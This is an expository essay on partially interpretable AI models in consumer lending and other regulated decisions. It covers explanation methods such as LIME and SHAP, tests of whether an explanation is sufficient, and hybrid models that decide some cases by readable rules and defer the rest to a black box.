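# Partially interpretable AI models and the documentation of their assumptions, training data and decision logic

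## Why regulated decisions need interpretable models and records

Banks, hospitals and public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help make decisions that regulators watch closely, such as who gets a loan, what a scan shows and who qualifies for a benefit. Many of these systems are predictive models, programs that turn facts about a person or a case into an estimate. People can follow some of these models from beginning to end and cannot follow others at all. Partially interpretable models fall in between, because people can follow a stated part of them. An organisation that uses any of these models may have to show a supervisor, a court or the person affected how it reached a decision. It can choose a model that people can read, or keep records and test results that partly make up for not being able to read the model, though in practice it usually needs to do both.

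The example throughout is consumer lending, where a bank uses a model to approve or decline applications for personal loans. I use it partly because lending is strictly regulated. According to *AI FAQS*, a guide from the American research organisation FinRegLab, consumer credit models face more demanding legal and regulatory requirements than models for other financial uses such as fraud detection. Lending is also an ordinary use of AI. The ECB, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, found that more of them used AI in 2024 than in 2023, and the banks in its workshops mostly scored credit with models built from decision trees. In that small sample, the ECB reported, a person usually made the credit decision with the model's help, though some small retail loans were approved automatically.

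### From past loans to a model

To build its model, the bank starts with records of loans it made years ago. They show what the bank knew about each applicant at the time, such as income, existing debts and missed payments, and how the loan turned out. These records are the training data. A computer procedure then searches for a formula or a set of rules that would have separated the good loans from the bad ones as accurately as possible. Statisticians call this search training. It produces the model, a fixed calculation that uses the facts of a new application to estimate how likely the applicant is to default.

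The model estimates the risk that an applicant won't repay, and the bank decides separately how much risk it will accept, so every decline depends on a policy choice as well as a prediction. The training data are also incomplete, because the bank can't know whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

A short rule list is the easiest kind of model to read. FinRegLab gives the example of a decision tree, a branching series of if-then questions. The tree first splits loans at $100,000. Below that amount, an applicant with fewer than five credit cards counts as low risk and anyone else as high risk; above it, the limit drops to three cards. A reader can trace any applicant through the tree in a few seconds and can also object to its rules, for instance by asking why a fifth credit card should make an applicant for a small loan high risk.

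Banks have long relied on scorecards, which add up points for each characteristic of the applicant. A scorecard is usually based on logistic regression, a statistical method that gives each characteristic its own separate effect on the score. In *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring*, Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues (2020) attribute the method's continued use to these separate effects. Auditors know how to read the model, and a bank can answer a rejected customer by pointing to the characteristics that lowered the score.

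A boosted-tree ensemble adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Training builds the trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones left. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a fraud-blocking model with 250 trees, each up to six questions deep. A single payment can therefore pass through up to 1,500 yes-or-no questions, and the system has a fifth of a second to process it. Any one of those questions may be as plain as the one about credit cards, but the combination is hard to understand. *Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk* (Davis, Lo and colleagues, 2023) reports the same problem in random forests, a related type of model in which the trees vote. Each tree gives its conditions for a given applicant, but nobody can make sense of the conditions of all the trees together.

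Neural networks are harder still to interpret. A network passes the applicant's facts through layers of small arithmetic units, each of which combines the previous layer's results using weights set in training. The quantities in the middle layers, known as latent features, may each mix total debt, number of cards and credit score. If the three most influential quantities all do so, as in a case FinRegLab imagines, it is very hard to tell what effect the debt alone had. The difficulty depends more on the model's size than on whether it is called a neural network, though, since a network with a single layer can be equivalent to logistic regression.

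A fully interpretable model is small and simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. A black box is a model that a person can't follow in this way. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) points out that credit models are black boxes to applicants either because they are complex or because they are proprietary. For example, the staff who built a secret scorecard can read it, but applicants can't. A bank can have the same problem when it buys a model from a vendor. In *Managing explanations*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) cite a British survey in which half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties.

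A bank would accept a black-box model mostly for its accuracy. On a public dataset of home-equity loans, Davis and colleagues reached 74.75% accuracy with a neural network and 70% to 72% with simple rules. That gap is small, but a lender with a large loan book may well think it worth having.

### Four people ask about the same loan

When a bank declines a mortgage application, the applicant wants to know why, whether the bank had the facts right, and what would change the decision. A common reply is a counterfactual explanation, which states a change that would have reversed the decision. In an example from Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the bank would have approved the mortgage if the applicant's average debt had been 15% lower.

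*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, tested on 8,860 adults whether credit applicants are better off when the bank discloses more. Each participant judged five invented credit decisions, three of which were wrongful rejections. One group saw all the data available to the algorithm, where the data came from and how the applicant compared with past applicants, but nothing about how the algorithm used it. Another group saw which factors counted, how heavily, and the exact rule.

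The first group judged 82% of the decisions correctly. The group that saw the rule scored seven percentage points lower but expressed more confidence in its ability to challenge a bad decision. The gap was widest for a rejected applicant whose income of £280,000 the algorithm had ignored. In the first group, 51% challenged that rejection, compared with about 31% of those who saw the rule. The researchers suspect that people who see a rule check whether the bank followed it and forget to ask whether the rule makes sense. The extra information may also make the error harder to notice.

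The applicants were imaginary and the algorithm was simplified, whereas a real applicant has more at stake and knows the facts better. Even so, the result is evidence against treating disclosure of the logic as sufficient protection. More than nine in ten people in every group did object when the algorithm used a debt-collection account that wasn't in the applicant's profile. Applicants seem much better at spotting a wrong fact about themselves than a bad rule.

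*Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a loan officer who used to review credit scores, income statements and employment history in a set order. The officer now also receives a model's recommendation with a list of risk factors, and must decide whether to follow, modify or override it. The bank needs a procedure for recording how the explanation affected the result. The paper cites research by Han and colleagues (2023), who found that laypeople trusted explanations that represented the model faithfully, whereas experts trusted explanations that matched what they already believed. An experienced officer might therefore accept a false explanation of the model because it sounds like good lending practice.

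The bank's validator has to judge the model as a whole, so an explanation of one declined loan is of little use. The validator needs to know how the model behaves across all applicants, including kinds of applicant the bank has rarely seen. Burt, Shirrell and colleagues write in *Beyond Explainability*, a guide from the data company Immuta and the Future of Privacy Forum, that validators are often data scientists from outside the project. Validators ask what the developers assumed, whether the data were good enough, and where the model is likely to fail. American bank supervisors call this work "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, uses the term for critical analysis by people with the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get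 something changed.

The regulator is furthest from the model and has the broadest questions. It asks whether the bank controls its models, treats groups of customers lawfully, and can account for a particular decision a year later. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* describes the last of these as the ability to reconstruct the reasoning behind any single decision from logs that would reveal tampering. A regulator also has to define what counts as a model. The Federal Reserve's guidance, which isn't enforceable, excludes deterministic rule-based processes that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A lending rule that a manager wrote down from habit would therefore seem to fall outside the guidance, while an identical rule derived statistically could fall inside it.

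People don't stay in just one of these four roles. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) reports an interview study by Hoffman and colleagues in which people took on the viewpoints of different roles at different times, including roles other than their own. For example, a loan officer on the phone with an angry customer has the same question as the applicant. People in different roles can also have conflicting interests. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) acknowledges that bank and customer may be adversaries, but its experiment on loan explanations had to assume that the bank was voluntarily giving truthful explanations, which an applicant or a regulator can't simply assume.

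### Interpretability, explanation, documentation and auditability

Interpretability and explainability have no agreed definitions. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "interpretability" for how a model arrives at an output and "explainability" for why it produced that output, while NIST, the US standards agency, defines the two words the other way round. The ECB found no uniform understanding of explainability among its banks. It helps to distinguish interpretability, explanation, documentation and auditability. A model is interpretable if a person can follow the model itself. An explanation is an account that somebody gives to somebody else. Documentation is a written record. A system is auditable if an outsider can check claims about it against evidence.

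The bank could have any one of these without the other three. For example, its lending model might be interpretable because it is a five-line rule list that any employee could follow. But the rejection letter might say only that the application "did not meet our criteria", nobody might have written down where the rules came from, and the bank might overwrite the old version whenever it changes a line. An applicant declined last spring would not learn why, and an outsider could not find out which rules applied.

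Even a readable model that the bank has kept intact doesn't show every choice made in building it. Bücker and colleagues built a scorecard on the home-equity data, using the number of months since the applicant's latest missed payment as one characteristic. An algorithm first divided applicants into bands by this number, but the default rate didn't rise or fall steadily from band to band. The competition that supplied the data required a steady trend, so the researchers merged two bands by hand. Anyone can read the points for the merged band in the finished scorecard, but only a written record shows that the original bands didn't follow a steady trend and that people merged two of them to create one.

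Explanations don't require an interpretable model. A separate method can generate a post-hoc explanation after a black box has given its output. Two widely used methods are LIME, which fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour around one applicant, and SHAP, which divides the score among the applicant's characteristics. The bank can send the result to the applicant even if nobody there understands the model.

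The reason a bank gives for declining an applicant depends on choices the applicant never sees. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes a case in which the leading reason for a decline changes when the comparison uses different credit profiles, even though the applicant's record and the model stay the same. Both reasons can be true, because each explains the decline relative to a different set of profiles. A bank that reports one reason without naming the comparison leaves out information the applicant would need to dispute it.

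A model can also be documented without being interpretable. A vendor might give a bank three hundred pages on its credit model but withhold the code and the data. The bank then can't see how the model reaches its decisions, give applicants reasons for them, or test whether the documentation is true.

An outside examiner can audit some claims about a black-box model that has almost no documentation, provided she has free access to the running system. If a bank claims that an applicant's postcode makes no difference, she can submit thousands of pairs of applications that are identical except for the postcode and compare the results. She does not need to follow the model, receive an explanation or read a file. However, her finding covers only the model that is running today. To check a decision from last year, she would need that year's version of the model and the applicant's data as they then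 stood, so somebody must have kept both.

### When nobody can read the model

A validator can catch a bad rule in a rule list by reading it, before it is applied to anyone. The validator can't read a black box this way and has to judge it by its behaviour. Where it isn't practical to evaluate a model's theoretical construction, the Federal Reserve lets a bank assess the model in other ways, such as by comparing it with other models. The bank also compares predictions with what borrowers went on to do, and watches for changes in its customers or the market that could make the model unreliable.

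All of these checks depend on records. Nobody can tell whether this year's applicants resemble the people in the training data unless someone described that data. The bank can learn little from a wrong forecast if it doesn't know which version of the model produced it. Burt and colleagues therefore ask for a record of who ran each test, what the test was, at what stage it was run and how the team responded. They also want the bank to document the trade-off between accuracy and explainability at the outset, so that any loss of explainability is deliberate.

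Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that regulators could allow some complex models that fall short of explainability standards if they perform clearly better than simpler ones and the shortfall is limited. In exchange, the bank would add safeguards such as frequent stability tests, closer human oversight and automatic mechanisms that halt the model in extreme conditions. They also point out that under existing rules, a model that is hard to explain tends to get a higher risk rating, which brings stricter requirements, so the explanation requirements are strictest for the models that are hardest to explain.

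Testing a model gives weaker assurance than reading its logic. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought to try, and the bank usually writes the documentation by which others judge it. This is a reason to keep as much of the model readable as the task allows, and to record carefully where the readable part ends. If a bank decides some applications by a plain rule and sends the rest to a black box, a validator can check the rule by reading it. For the black box, the validator has only test results, and can't interpret them unless the bank recorded which applications went to the black box and which were decided by the rule.

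## What counts as partial interpretability

A lender might call its model partly interpretable if it runs every application through a neural network and attaches a chart of the most influential factors. Another lender might say the same if it declines some applications by a plain rule and sends only the rest to a neural network. Only the second lender can guarantee that the reason it gives an applicant decided the outcome, and only for applications the rule declined.

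A model is partially interpretable if people can follow exactly how it makes a stated part of its decisions, or a stated part of each decision, but can't follow the rest. The part they can follow has to be the calculation the model actually uses, not an approximation of it, however close.

### By case, by component and by stage

A model that is partial by case makes decisions that people can follow in only some cases. Frost, Lipton and colleagues (2024), in *Partially Interpretable Models with Guarantees on Coverage and Accuracy*, give the example of a model that classifies masses on mammograms as benign or malignant. It first applies three short rules, one of which classifies a round mass with a circumscribed (sharply outlined) margin as benign. If no rule fits, the model passes the case to a neural network, a step called deferral, and the network classifies the mass without an explanation.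 The rules handle 63% of the test cases, a share known as the model's coverage. The combined model is right 79% of the time, within one percentage point of the network alone.

Other models have only some interpretable components, so people can follow part of every prediction. Suppose a bank adds a neural network's adjustment to an ordinary scorecard. The scorecard gives an applicant 620 points, above the pass mark of 600, but the bank declines her. She can check all 620 points and work out that the network took off more than 20, but nobody can tell her why it did.

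A model is partially interpretable by stage when people can follow one step of its pipeline but not another. For example, a network might read an applicant's bank statements and label her income irregular, and a short rule might then use that label to set her loan limit. Anyone can check the rule, but not how the network arrived at the label. Similarly, in concept bottleneck models, a network turns raw data into concepts that people understand, and a second step makes predictions from those concepts.

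The second step of a concept model, from concepts to an answer, is meant to be readable, but Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026) point out in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* that researchers commonly use another neural network for it. In a model that identifies birds in photographs, Schwartz and colleagues used a decision tree instead and let it defer hard cases to a black box. Their model was as accurate as a concept model whose second step had 60,000 parameters, and people could follow the tree's decision on 57% of the data. The model is therefore interpretable at only one stage and only in some cases. The 57% refers only to the step from concepts to species, and how the network judged that a bird has a hooked beak remains obscure.

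### The sufficiency test

Suppose a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns 15K, gives the salary as the reason, and then lends to someone who earns 10K. Frost and colleagues use this example to show what is wrong with many explanations. The salary can't have been the whole reason, because someone who earned less got a loan. Perhaps the applicant on 10K had no debts, and an accurate explanation would have included debts.

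An explanation is sufficient if every case that meets its stated condition gets the same decision. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) measures sufficiency as the share of people who get the same decision as an applicant, out of everyone who meets the condition given to that applicant. The explanation is fully sufficient only if this share is 1.

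They tried the measure on Anchors, a post-hoc method that searches for a simple rule under which a black box nearly always gives the same answer. The black box was a boosted-tree model that predicted from US census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. For one 38-year-old man, Anchors produced a rule that 7,438 people in the test data met. The model put 7,049 of them in the lower income group, as it did him, so the rule scored 0.95 and had 389 exceptions. A stricter setting gave a narrower rule that scored 0.98, with 35 exceptions among 1,690 people. The narrower rule included an upper limit on the census sampling weight. Patel (2026) notes in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* that this weight is the number of people a row represents and isn't a fact about the person.

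Anchors gave the broader rule as the explanation for 2,364 people, and the model put all of them in the lower group. The 389 exceptions also met the rule, but they are easy to miss because Anchors gave some other explanation for them. A bank that compared its rejection letters with its decisions would find no contradiction. To find the exceptions, it would have to look up everyone who met the rule, including people it approved, who would not have received a rejection letter.

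Even a plain rule list can fail the test if the bank's explanation leaves out a condition. For example, a list might approve anyone earning over 60K and then decline anyone with more than two missed payments. "You missed more than two payments" is not a sufficient reason, since a high earner with three missed payments gets the loan. The sufficient reason is "you earn 60K or less and missed more than two payments", because an explanation has to include every condition the list tested to reach the decision. Frost and colleagues note an exception when every rule in the list leads to a decline, since the order then doesn't matter and each condition is sufficient by itself.

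Hybrid models often fail for a different reason. Many use a separate gate to choose which cases go to the readable part and which to the black box. Two applicants may both meet a rule for declining, but the gate sends one to the rule and the other to the black box, which approves her. Meeting the rule is then not a sufficient reason for the first applicant's rejection. Of seven earlier approaches that Frost and colleagues compared, only one avoided this failure. The remedy is to let the readable part determine which cases to defer to the black box, as the algorithms in the next section do.

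A scorecard with a remainder usually fails too, since two applicants with the same scorecard total, say 620 points, can get different decisions. It can pass for some applicants if the designers cap the remainder. If the network can move a score by at most 30 points and the pass mark is 600, nobody with a scorecard total below 570 can get a loan, so that total is a sufficient reason for refusal.

A reason can pass the test without being useful. Frost and colleagues give the example of a bank that tells an applicant she was declined because her credit utilisation, the share of her available credit in use, is exactly 34.12%. Even if that reason were sufficient, she could do little with it, whereas "above 20%" would let her plan. If she then brought it down to 19%, her next application might still go to the black box, which might also decline her. A sufficient reason can also be a bad one, as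 it would be if a bank declined everyone born in March.

### A black box with LIME or SHAP attached

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method for explaining any model's predictions. To explain one declined application, LIME makes thousands of altered copies of it, such as one with a slightly higher income or a smaller debt, and gets the model's score for each. It then fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of the characteristics, to those scores. Copies close to the original count for more in the fit. The weights in the formula are the explanation. A large weight on debt means that the score changed a lot when debt changed.

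*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which divides one prediction among the characteristics using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. Suppose a model uses only income and debt, and predicts an average default risk of 10% for a comparison group and 30% for one applicant. With her income and other people's debts, the average prediction is 14%. With her debts and other people's incomes, it is 20%. Her income therefore adds 4 points if included before her debts (from 10 to 14) and 10 points if included after them (from 20 to 30), so SHAP assigns it the average, 7 points. Her debts add 10 or 16 points, depending on the order, and are assigned 13. The two values add up to the 20-point gap. Twelve characteristics have 4,096 combinations, so a common version called KernelSHAP evaluates only a sample.

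Neither LIME nor SHAP produces a condition stating which cases an explanation covers. "Income: 7 points" doesn't show which other applicants it holds for, so nobody can look for a counterexample, such as an applicant with an income of 10K who got the loan. Schwartz and colleagues make the same complaint about LIME, SHAP and similar methods, whose users typically don't know how accurate the approximation is or how far it extends. Dasgupta and colleagues proved a weaker result for SHAP, that two cases with identical SHAP values must get the same prediction because the values add up to it. In practice, hardly any two applicants have identical values, and LIME lacks even this property.

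A small decision tree fitted to the black box's outputs gives conditions, but they may be wrong. Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) warn in *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* that an explanation simple enough to understand may diverge significantly from the model's predictions. The bank could make the tree's conditions true by letting the tree decide the cases it covers. Partially interpretable models get their guarantee this way, but it would change the bank's model.

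Post-hoc methods also disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 had encountered conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers then compared six methods, including on a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, and found frequent disagreement, with at least as much for neural networks as for logistic regression. In a separate user study, 86% of responses came from people who either relied on arbitrary habits, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to settle the conflict.

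A dishonest lender could hide how its model makes decisions from LIME and SHAP. Both methods test the model on artificial applications, which it can treat differently from real ones. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates this with a model that judged German loan applicants by gender. For most applicants, the top factor in the explanation was the size of the loan payments relative to income.

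Discrimination can also go unnoticed when no one tries to hide it. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), SHAP splits credit between a protected characteristic and the proxies correlated with it, regardless of what caused the prediction.

Better versions of these methods may not solve the problem. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other cases. They prove that SHAP values and anchors are uninformative if the reader knows only that the model is a decision tree, but that both become informative once the reader also knows the tree is shallow. SHAP is therefore most useful to outsiders for simple models, which are already easier to understand without it. The researchers say the result could be applied by publishing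 a guarantee about the model's simplicity or stability alongside each explanation.

An explanation can depend on the type of model and how its inputs are prepared, as well as on the comparison group. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that models of different types can agree on their predictions and still differ in their SHAP values. A bank that replaced its model could therefore make the same decisions but give different reasons for them. Patel kept a model fixed and grouped people's ages into bands before the model received them. Depending on the banding, the SHAP value for age changed by a large amount for 45% to 94% of the 120 people in the test, while their predicted class stayed the same. Part of that reflects a real change in the input, since the model no longer received exact ages. LIME's values varied so much between runs that in four of the six bandings the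 effect of banding was no larger than that variation.

I think post-hoc methods still have some use. In Patel's test the ranking of characteristics barely changed, which matters if a rejection letter lists only the top few. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tried to rebuild models' predictions from explanations alone, and SHAP did best on real data with related characteristics. But when they deliberately damaged some explanations, the damaged ones scored better on two common quality measures, so a good quality score from a vendor is weak evidence that an explanation is good. A validator can use LIME or SHAP to find things worth investigating, but the underlying model is still a black box.

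### Eligibility rules, income constraints and written reasoning

A bank that declines everyone under 18 and everyone with a recent bankruptcy, then scores the remaining applicants with a neural network, has a partially interpretable model. The rules pass the sufficiency test as long as nothing later overrides them. If a branch manager can make an exception for a bankrupt customer, a recent bankruptcy is no longer sufficient for a decline. The rules may also cover very few applicants. If they catch 3%, the black box decides the other 97%, and being over 18 doesn't explain why any of them got a loan.

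A monotonic constraint is harder to classify. It guarantees that raising one input, with everything else unchanged, never moves the score in the wrong direction. To ensure that higher income never lowers a credit score, engineers can build the network from units whose output never falls as their input rises, and allow no negative weights on the paths from income to the score. The guarantee is exact, so an applicant earning 15K never scores lower than an otherwise identical applicant earning 10K. But real applicants usually differ in other ways, so "your income was too low" still fails as an explanation.

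If the monotonicity constraint covers every characteristic, each declined applicant has a sufficient reason, because the bank would also decline anyone who is no better on any of them. But that reason has to include every characteristic on the application form, and it may apply to hardly anyone else. I would count a monotonic network as a black box with one useful, checkable property, because nobody can follow how it reached a particular score.

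A language model that writes out its reasoning before answering fails the test, because the reasoning is more output from the same network and nothing in the design forces the answer to follow from it. Two applicants could get the same written reason and opposite decisions. The bank could fix this by using the language model only to extract facts, such as months in the current job, and applying a fixed rule to them. The system would then be partially interpretable by stage. A later section covers whether the written reasoning is worth keeping as a record.

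### Partly mapped neural networks

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network by studying its internal workings, which LIME and SHAP ignore. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and describes a gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. Researchers have mapped parts of some networks, but the figures reported with these maps are easy to mistake for the share of the network they cover.

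One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activity from a small number of active features, in the hope that each feature means something. Researchers often grade it by variance explained, the share of the variation in that activity that it reproduces. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that this figure can be very misleading. Their autoencoders for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance, but almost all of the variance lay along a single direction, which is easy to reproduce. The autoencoders missed 33% of the remaining variance, which was only about 0.1% of the total but is where Delisle and Tan locate the content.

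The maps can also differ between training runs. When Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on the older model GPT-2 from different random starting points, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features in one autoencoder had no match in another. Removing the dominant direction before training largely fixed this for the top features, but only 44% to 68% of all features recurred.

Other researchers trace circuits, the chains of features behind a particular behaviour. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews work on how a small language model makes verbs agree with their subjects. Circuits of about 100 features accounted for most of the behaviour, but the circuits that people had interpreted were smaller and had a faithfulness of only 0.21. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit alone does the task as well as the whole model. Removing the parts the features did not capture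 severely disrupted the model.

*Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a method that swaps parts of a language model for more readable replacements. For a given prompt, the swapped version reproduces the original exactly, but only because added error terms correct for what the replacements miss. These terms are much like the remainder in a scorecard with a neural adjustment. The swapped version also keeps the original's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, and leaves them unexplained. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that, in a chess-playing network, each replacement part explained more than 60% of the variance in the output of the part it replaced.

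Coverage of 60% means that people can follow 60% of the decisions exactly, which none of these percentages measures. A map that explains 60% of the variance may leave something out of every decision, and the missing part could have determined the result. A partly mapped network therefore fails the sufficiency test unless someone can turn the map into a condition that determines the decision in every case that meets it. The maps may still help a validator find a fault that ordinary testing missed, but Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of relying on them.

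## Models that explain some cases and pass the rest to a black box

A deferring model first sends every application to its readable part, usually a rule list or a small decision tree, which returns "approve", "decline" or "defer". The black box decides only the deferred cases. Because the readable part also determines which cases are deferred, its rules are sufficient to explain every approval or decline it returns.

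The bank can choose how many cases to defer, from all of them, which is the same as using the black box alone, to none, which makes the model fully interpretable. Researchers usually call anything in between a hybrid model. Hybrids are attractive because many cases are easy. A bank may not need hundreds of trees to turn down an applicant with no income and four recent defaults, even if it needs them to judge someone with irregular earnings and one late payment.

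### The price of a deferral

To build a hybrid, designers have to decide how many extra errors they would accept in exchange for readable decisions. The usual method is to charge a price for each deferral. Training then looks for the model with the lowest value of

error rate + λ × share of cases deferred

where λ (lambda) is the price. If λ is 0.05, the bank will accept up to five extra errors for every hundred cases it moves from the black box to the rules. Schwartz and colleagues point out that the formula resembles one in older work, going back to 1970, on classifiers that may refuse to answer. The purpose there was to avoid mistakes in uncertain cases, and it made no difference whether people could read the model.

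Suppose a bank tests a hybrid on 10,000 past loans. The rules cover 6,000 of them and get 8% of those wrong, while the black box would get 7% wrong. The other 4,000 loans are harder. The black box gets 14.5% of them wrong, and the rules would get 22% wrong if applied to them.

| Model | Errors on the 6,000 covered loans | Errors on the other 4,000 | Total error | Share deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
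| Black box alone | 420 | 580 | 10.0% | 100% |
| Hybrid | 480 | 580 | 10.6% | 40% |
| Rules alone | 480 | 880 | 13.6% | 0% |

Moving the 6,000 easier loans from the black box to the rules adds 60 errors, or one per hundred loans. Moving the other 4,000 as well adds 300 errors, or 7.5 per hundred. The hybrid is the best choice for any λ between 0.01 and 0.075. At 0.05, for example, the formula gives 0.150 for the black box, 0.126 for the hybrid and 0.136 for the rules. Below 0.01, the bank values readable decisions so little that it should use the black box for everyone, and above 0.075 it should use the rules for everyone.

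This formula counts all errors equally, which rarely suits a lender. A borrower who defaults usually costs the bank more than a good applicant it turned away, so the cost of 60 extra errors depends on how many are of each kind. The total also doesn't show which applicants the errors affect. In this example, the bank is wrong most often about the applicants who get no readable reason, 14.5% of the time compared with 8%.

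The bank can set a hard limit on deferrals, such as 40% of cases, instead of a penalty for them, and look for the most accurate model within that limit. A limit is easier to write into a policy and to check afterwards. With a penalty, the bank finds out how much the model defers only after training it.

A price can also miss the best model altogether. Schwartz and colleagues show this with an invented dataset of only seven cases, for which there are four models worth considering:

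- defer no cases and make three errors
- defer three cases and make two errors
- defer four cases and make one error
- defer all seven cases and make no errors

If the limit is three deferrals, the model with two errors is the best one allowed, but no penalty per deferral would select it. It beats deferring nothing only if a deferral is penalized less than a third as much as an error, and it beats deferring four cases only if a deferral is penalized more than an error. A bank that used a penalty and then applied its limit would end up with three errors instead of two, a loss of 14 percentage points in accuracy on seven cases. The loss approaches 25 points on larger, constructed datasets. But on 13 real datasets, a method that respected the limit exactly scored on average less than 0.3 points higher than one that used a penalty.

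### Choosing rules one at a time

The number of possible rule lists is enormous, so most methods don't try them all. The algorithm that Frost and colleagues propose is greedy, meaning that it takes the best available rule at each step and never goes back. It starts with a set of candidate rules, such as "decline if there are more than two missed payments", and works as follows:

1. Ignore any rule that covers too few of the remaining training cases.
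2. Among the other rules, pick the one with the lowest error rate on the remaining cases, and add it to the end of the list.
3. Remove the cases that this rule covers.
4. Repeat until the list covers the target share of cases, then finish it with "otherwise, defer".

The black box played no part in these steps and mattered only when the researchers decided how many rules to keep. In their experiments, they kept as many as they could while the hybrid's error on a separate set of cases stayed within half a percentage point of the black box's.

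Greedy methods can go badly wrong because a rule that looks good early on may spoil later choices. Frost and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse their algorithm's list can be than a good one. Suppose there is a good list that has k rules, covers a share c of the training cases and gets a share b of those wrong. With suitable settings, their algorithm finds a list that has at most 4k rules, covers at least a share c/2 of the cases and gets at most a share 4b of those wrong. If the good list has three rules, covers 60% of loans and gets 3% of those wrong, the algorithm's list will have at most 12 rules, cover at least 30% of loans and get at most 12% of those wrong.

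The proof compares the algorithm's choices with the good list at every step. The algorithm stops when it has covered half as many cases as the good list does, so until then at least half of the good list's cases remain. Some of the good list's rules may cover fewer of the remaining cases than the algorithm's minimum, which is c/4k of all cases. There are at most k such rules, so together they cover at most a quarter of the good list's cases. The good list's larger rules must therefore cover at least another quarter. Even if all the good list's errors fall within that quarter, the average error rate there is only 4b. At least one of the larger rules is no worse than this average, and the algorithm picks the best rule available, so every rule it picks has an error rate of at most 4b, and so does the whole list. The minimum size also keeps the list short, because rules that each cover at least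 c/4k of the cases soon reach the target.

Designers can loosen some of the three guarantees to tighten others. For example, the same proof allows an error rate of at most 1.25b, but the list may then have 10k rules and cover only a tenth as many cases as the good list.

However, the guarantee can require long rules. The averaging step works only if the good list's rules don't overlap, so the proof rewrites them. The third rule, for example, becomes "the first rule doesn't apply, the second doesn't apply, and the third does". To be sure of finding a comparable set of rules, the algorithm has to search combinations of up to k of the original rules. If k is five, the result could be 20 rules with five conditions each, which few people would call readable. Frost and colleagues allowed at most three conditions per rule in their experiments, which kept the rules short but meant that the guarantee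 didn't cover comparisons with longer lists.

The guarantee also applies to the training data, and new applicants may differ. Frost and colleagues give a formula for the number of cases needed to rule out a large difference. For example, a bank might use a list of five rules, chosen from 1,000 candidates, that covers at least half of all cases. Under the formula, it would need about 1.4 million past loans to be 95% sure that the list's coverage and error rate on new applicants are within five percentage points of the training figures. The formula is very cautious, and in practice a bank would measure both figures on loans it had kept out of training.

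The experimental results are much better than the guarantee. On 13 datasets, the hybrids were on average 0.2 percentage points less accurate than the black box, and the largest loss was about one point. Coverage averaged 68.6% but ranged from 12% on a heart disease dataset to almost 100% on one about reoffending. On data about home-equity credit, 28 rules covered 98% of applicants. The hybrid was right 72.1% of the time, compared with 72.3% for the black box, so a lender with that result might not need the black box.

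Coverage also depends on how many rules the designers keep. The three rules in the mammogram example covered 63% of the test cases. In repeat runs on ten different splits of the same data, the hybrids averaged 15 rules, covered 95% and lost about half a point of accuracy. A vendor who quotes a coverage figure should therefore also say how many rules the model uses.

### Adding rules to an existing black box

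Many banks already have a black box, sometimes one they bought and can't inspect. *Hybrid Predictive Models* (Wang and Lin, 2021) presents a method for this situation that needs only the black box's predictions on the training cases and the true outcomes, so a vendor wouldn't have to reveal how its model works. Wang and Lin suggest that the black box could even be a human expert, with the rules taking over the routine part of the expert's work.

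Their hybrid rule set has one group of rules for positive answers and another for negative ones. A case that meets any positive rule gets a positive answer. A case that meets only negative rules gets a negative answer, and a case that meets no rule goes to the black box. Training uses the same kind of formula as in the loan example, with an added penalty for every condition in the rules. This penalty keeps the rules short and speeds up the search, which can ignore from the start any rule that covers too few cases to outweigh the penalty for its conditions.

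The search begins with no rules, so the black box handles every case. It then makes thousands of small changes. Some remove a rule to make the model simpler, others add a rule to raise coverage, and others are aimed at a case the model gets wrong. The search keeps changes that improve the total. Early on, it also keeps some that make the total worse, to avoid getting stuck with a mediocre set of rules.

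Wang and Lin also built a hybrid linear model, which works like a scorecard with two pass marks. The bank would approve anyone above the upper mark, decline anyone below the lower one, and send everyone in between to the black box. This model trains much faster than the rule set, taking about one minute instead of 11 on US census data. But it generally needs more characteristics than the rule set needs conditions, because a small change to one weight can move many people across a pass mark.

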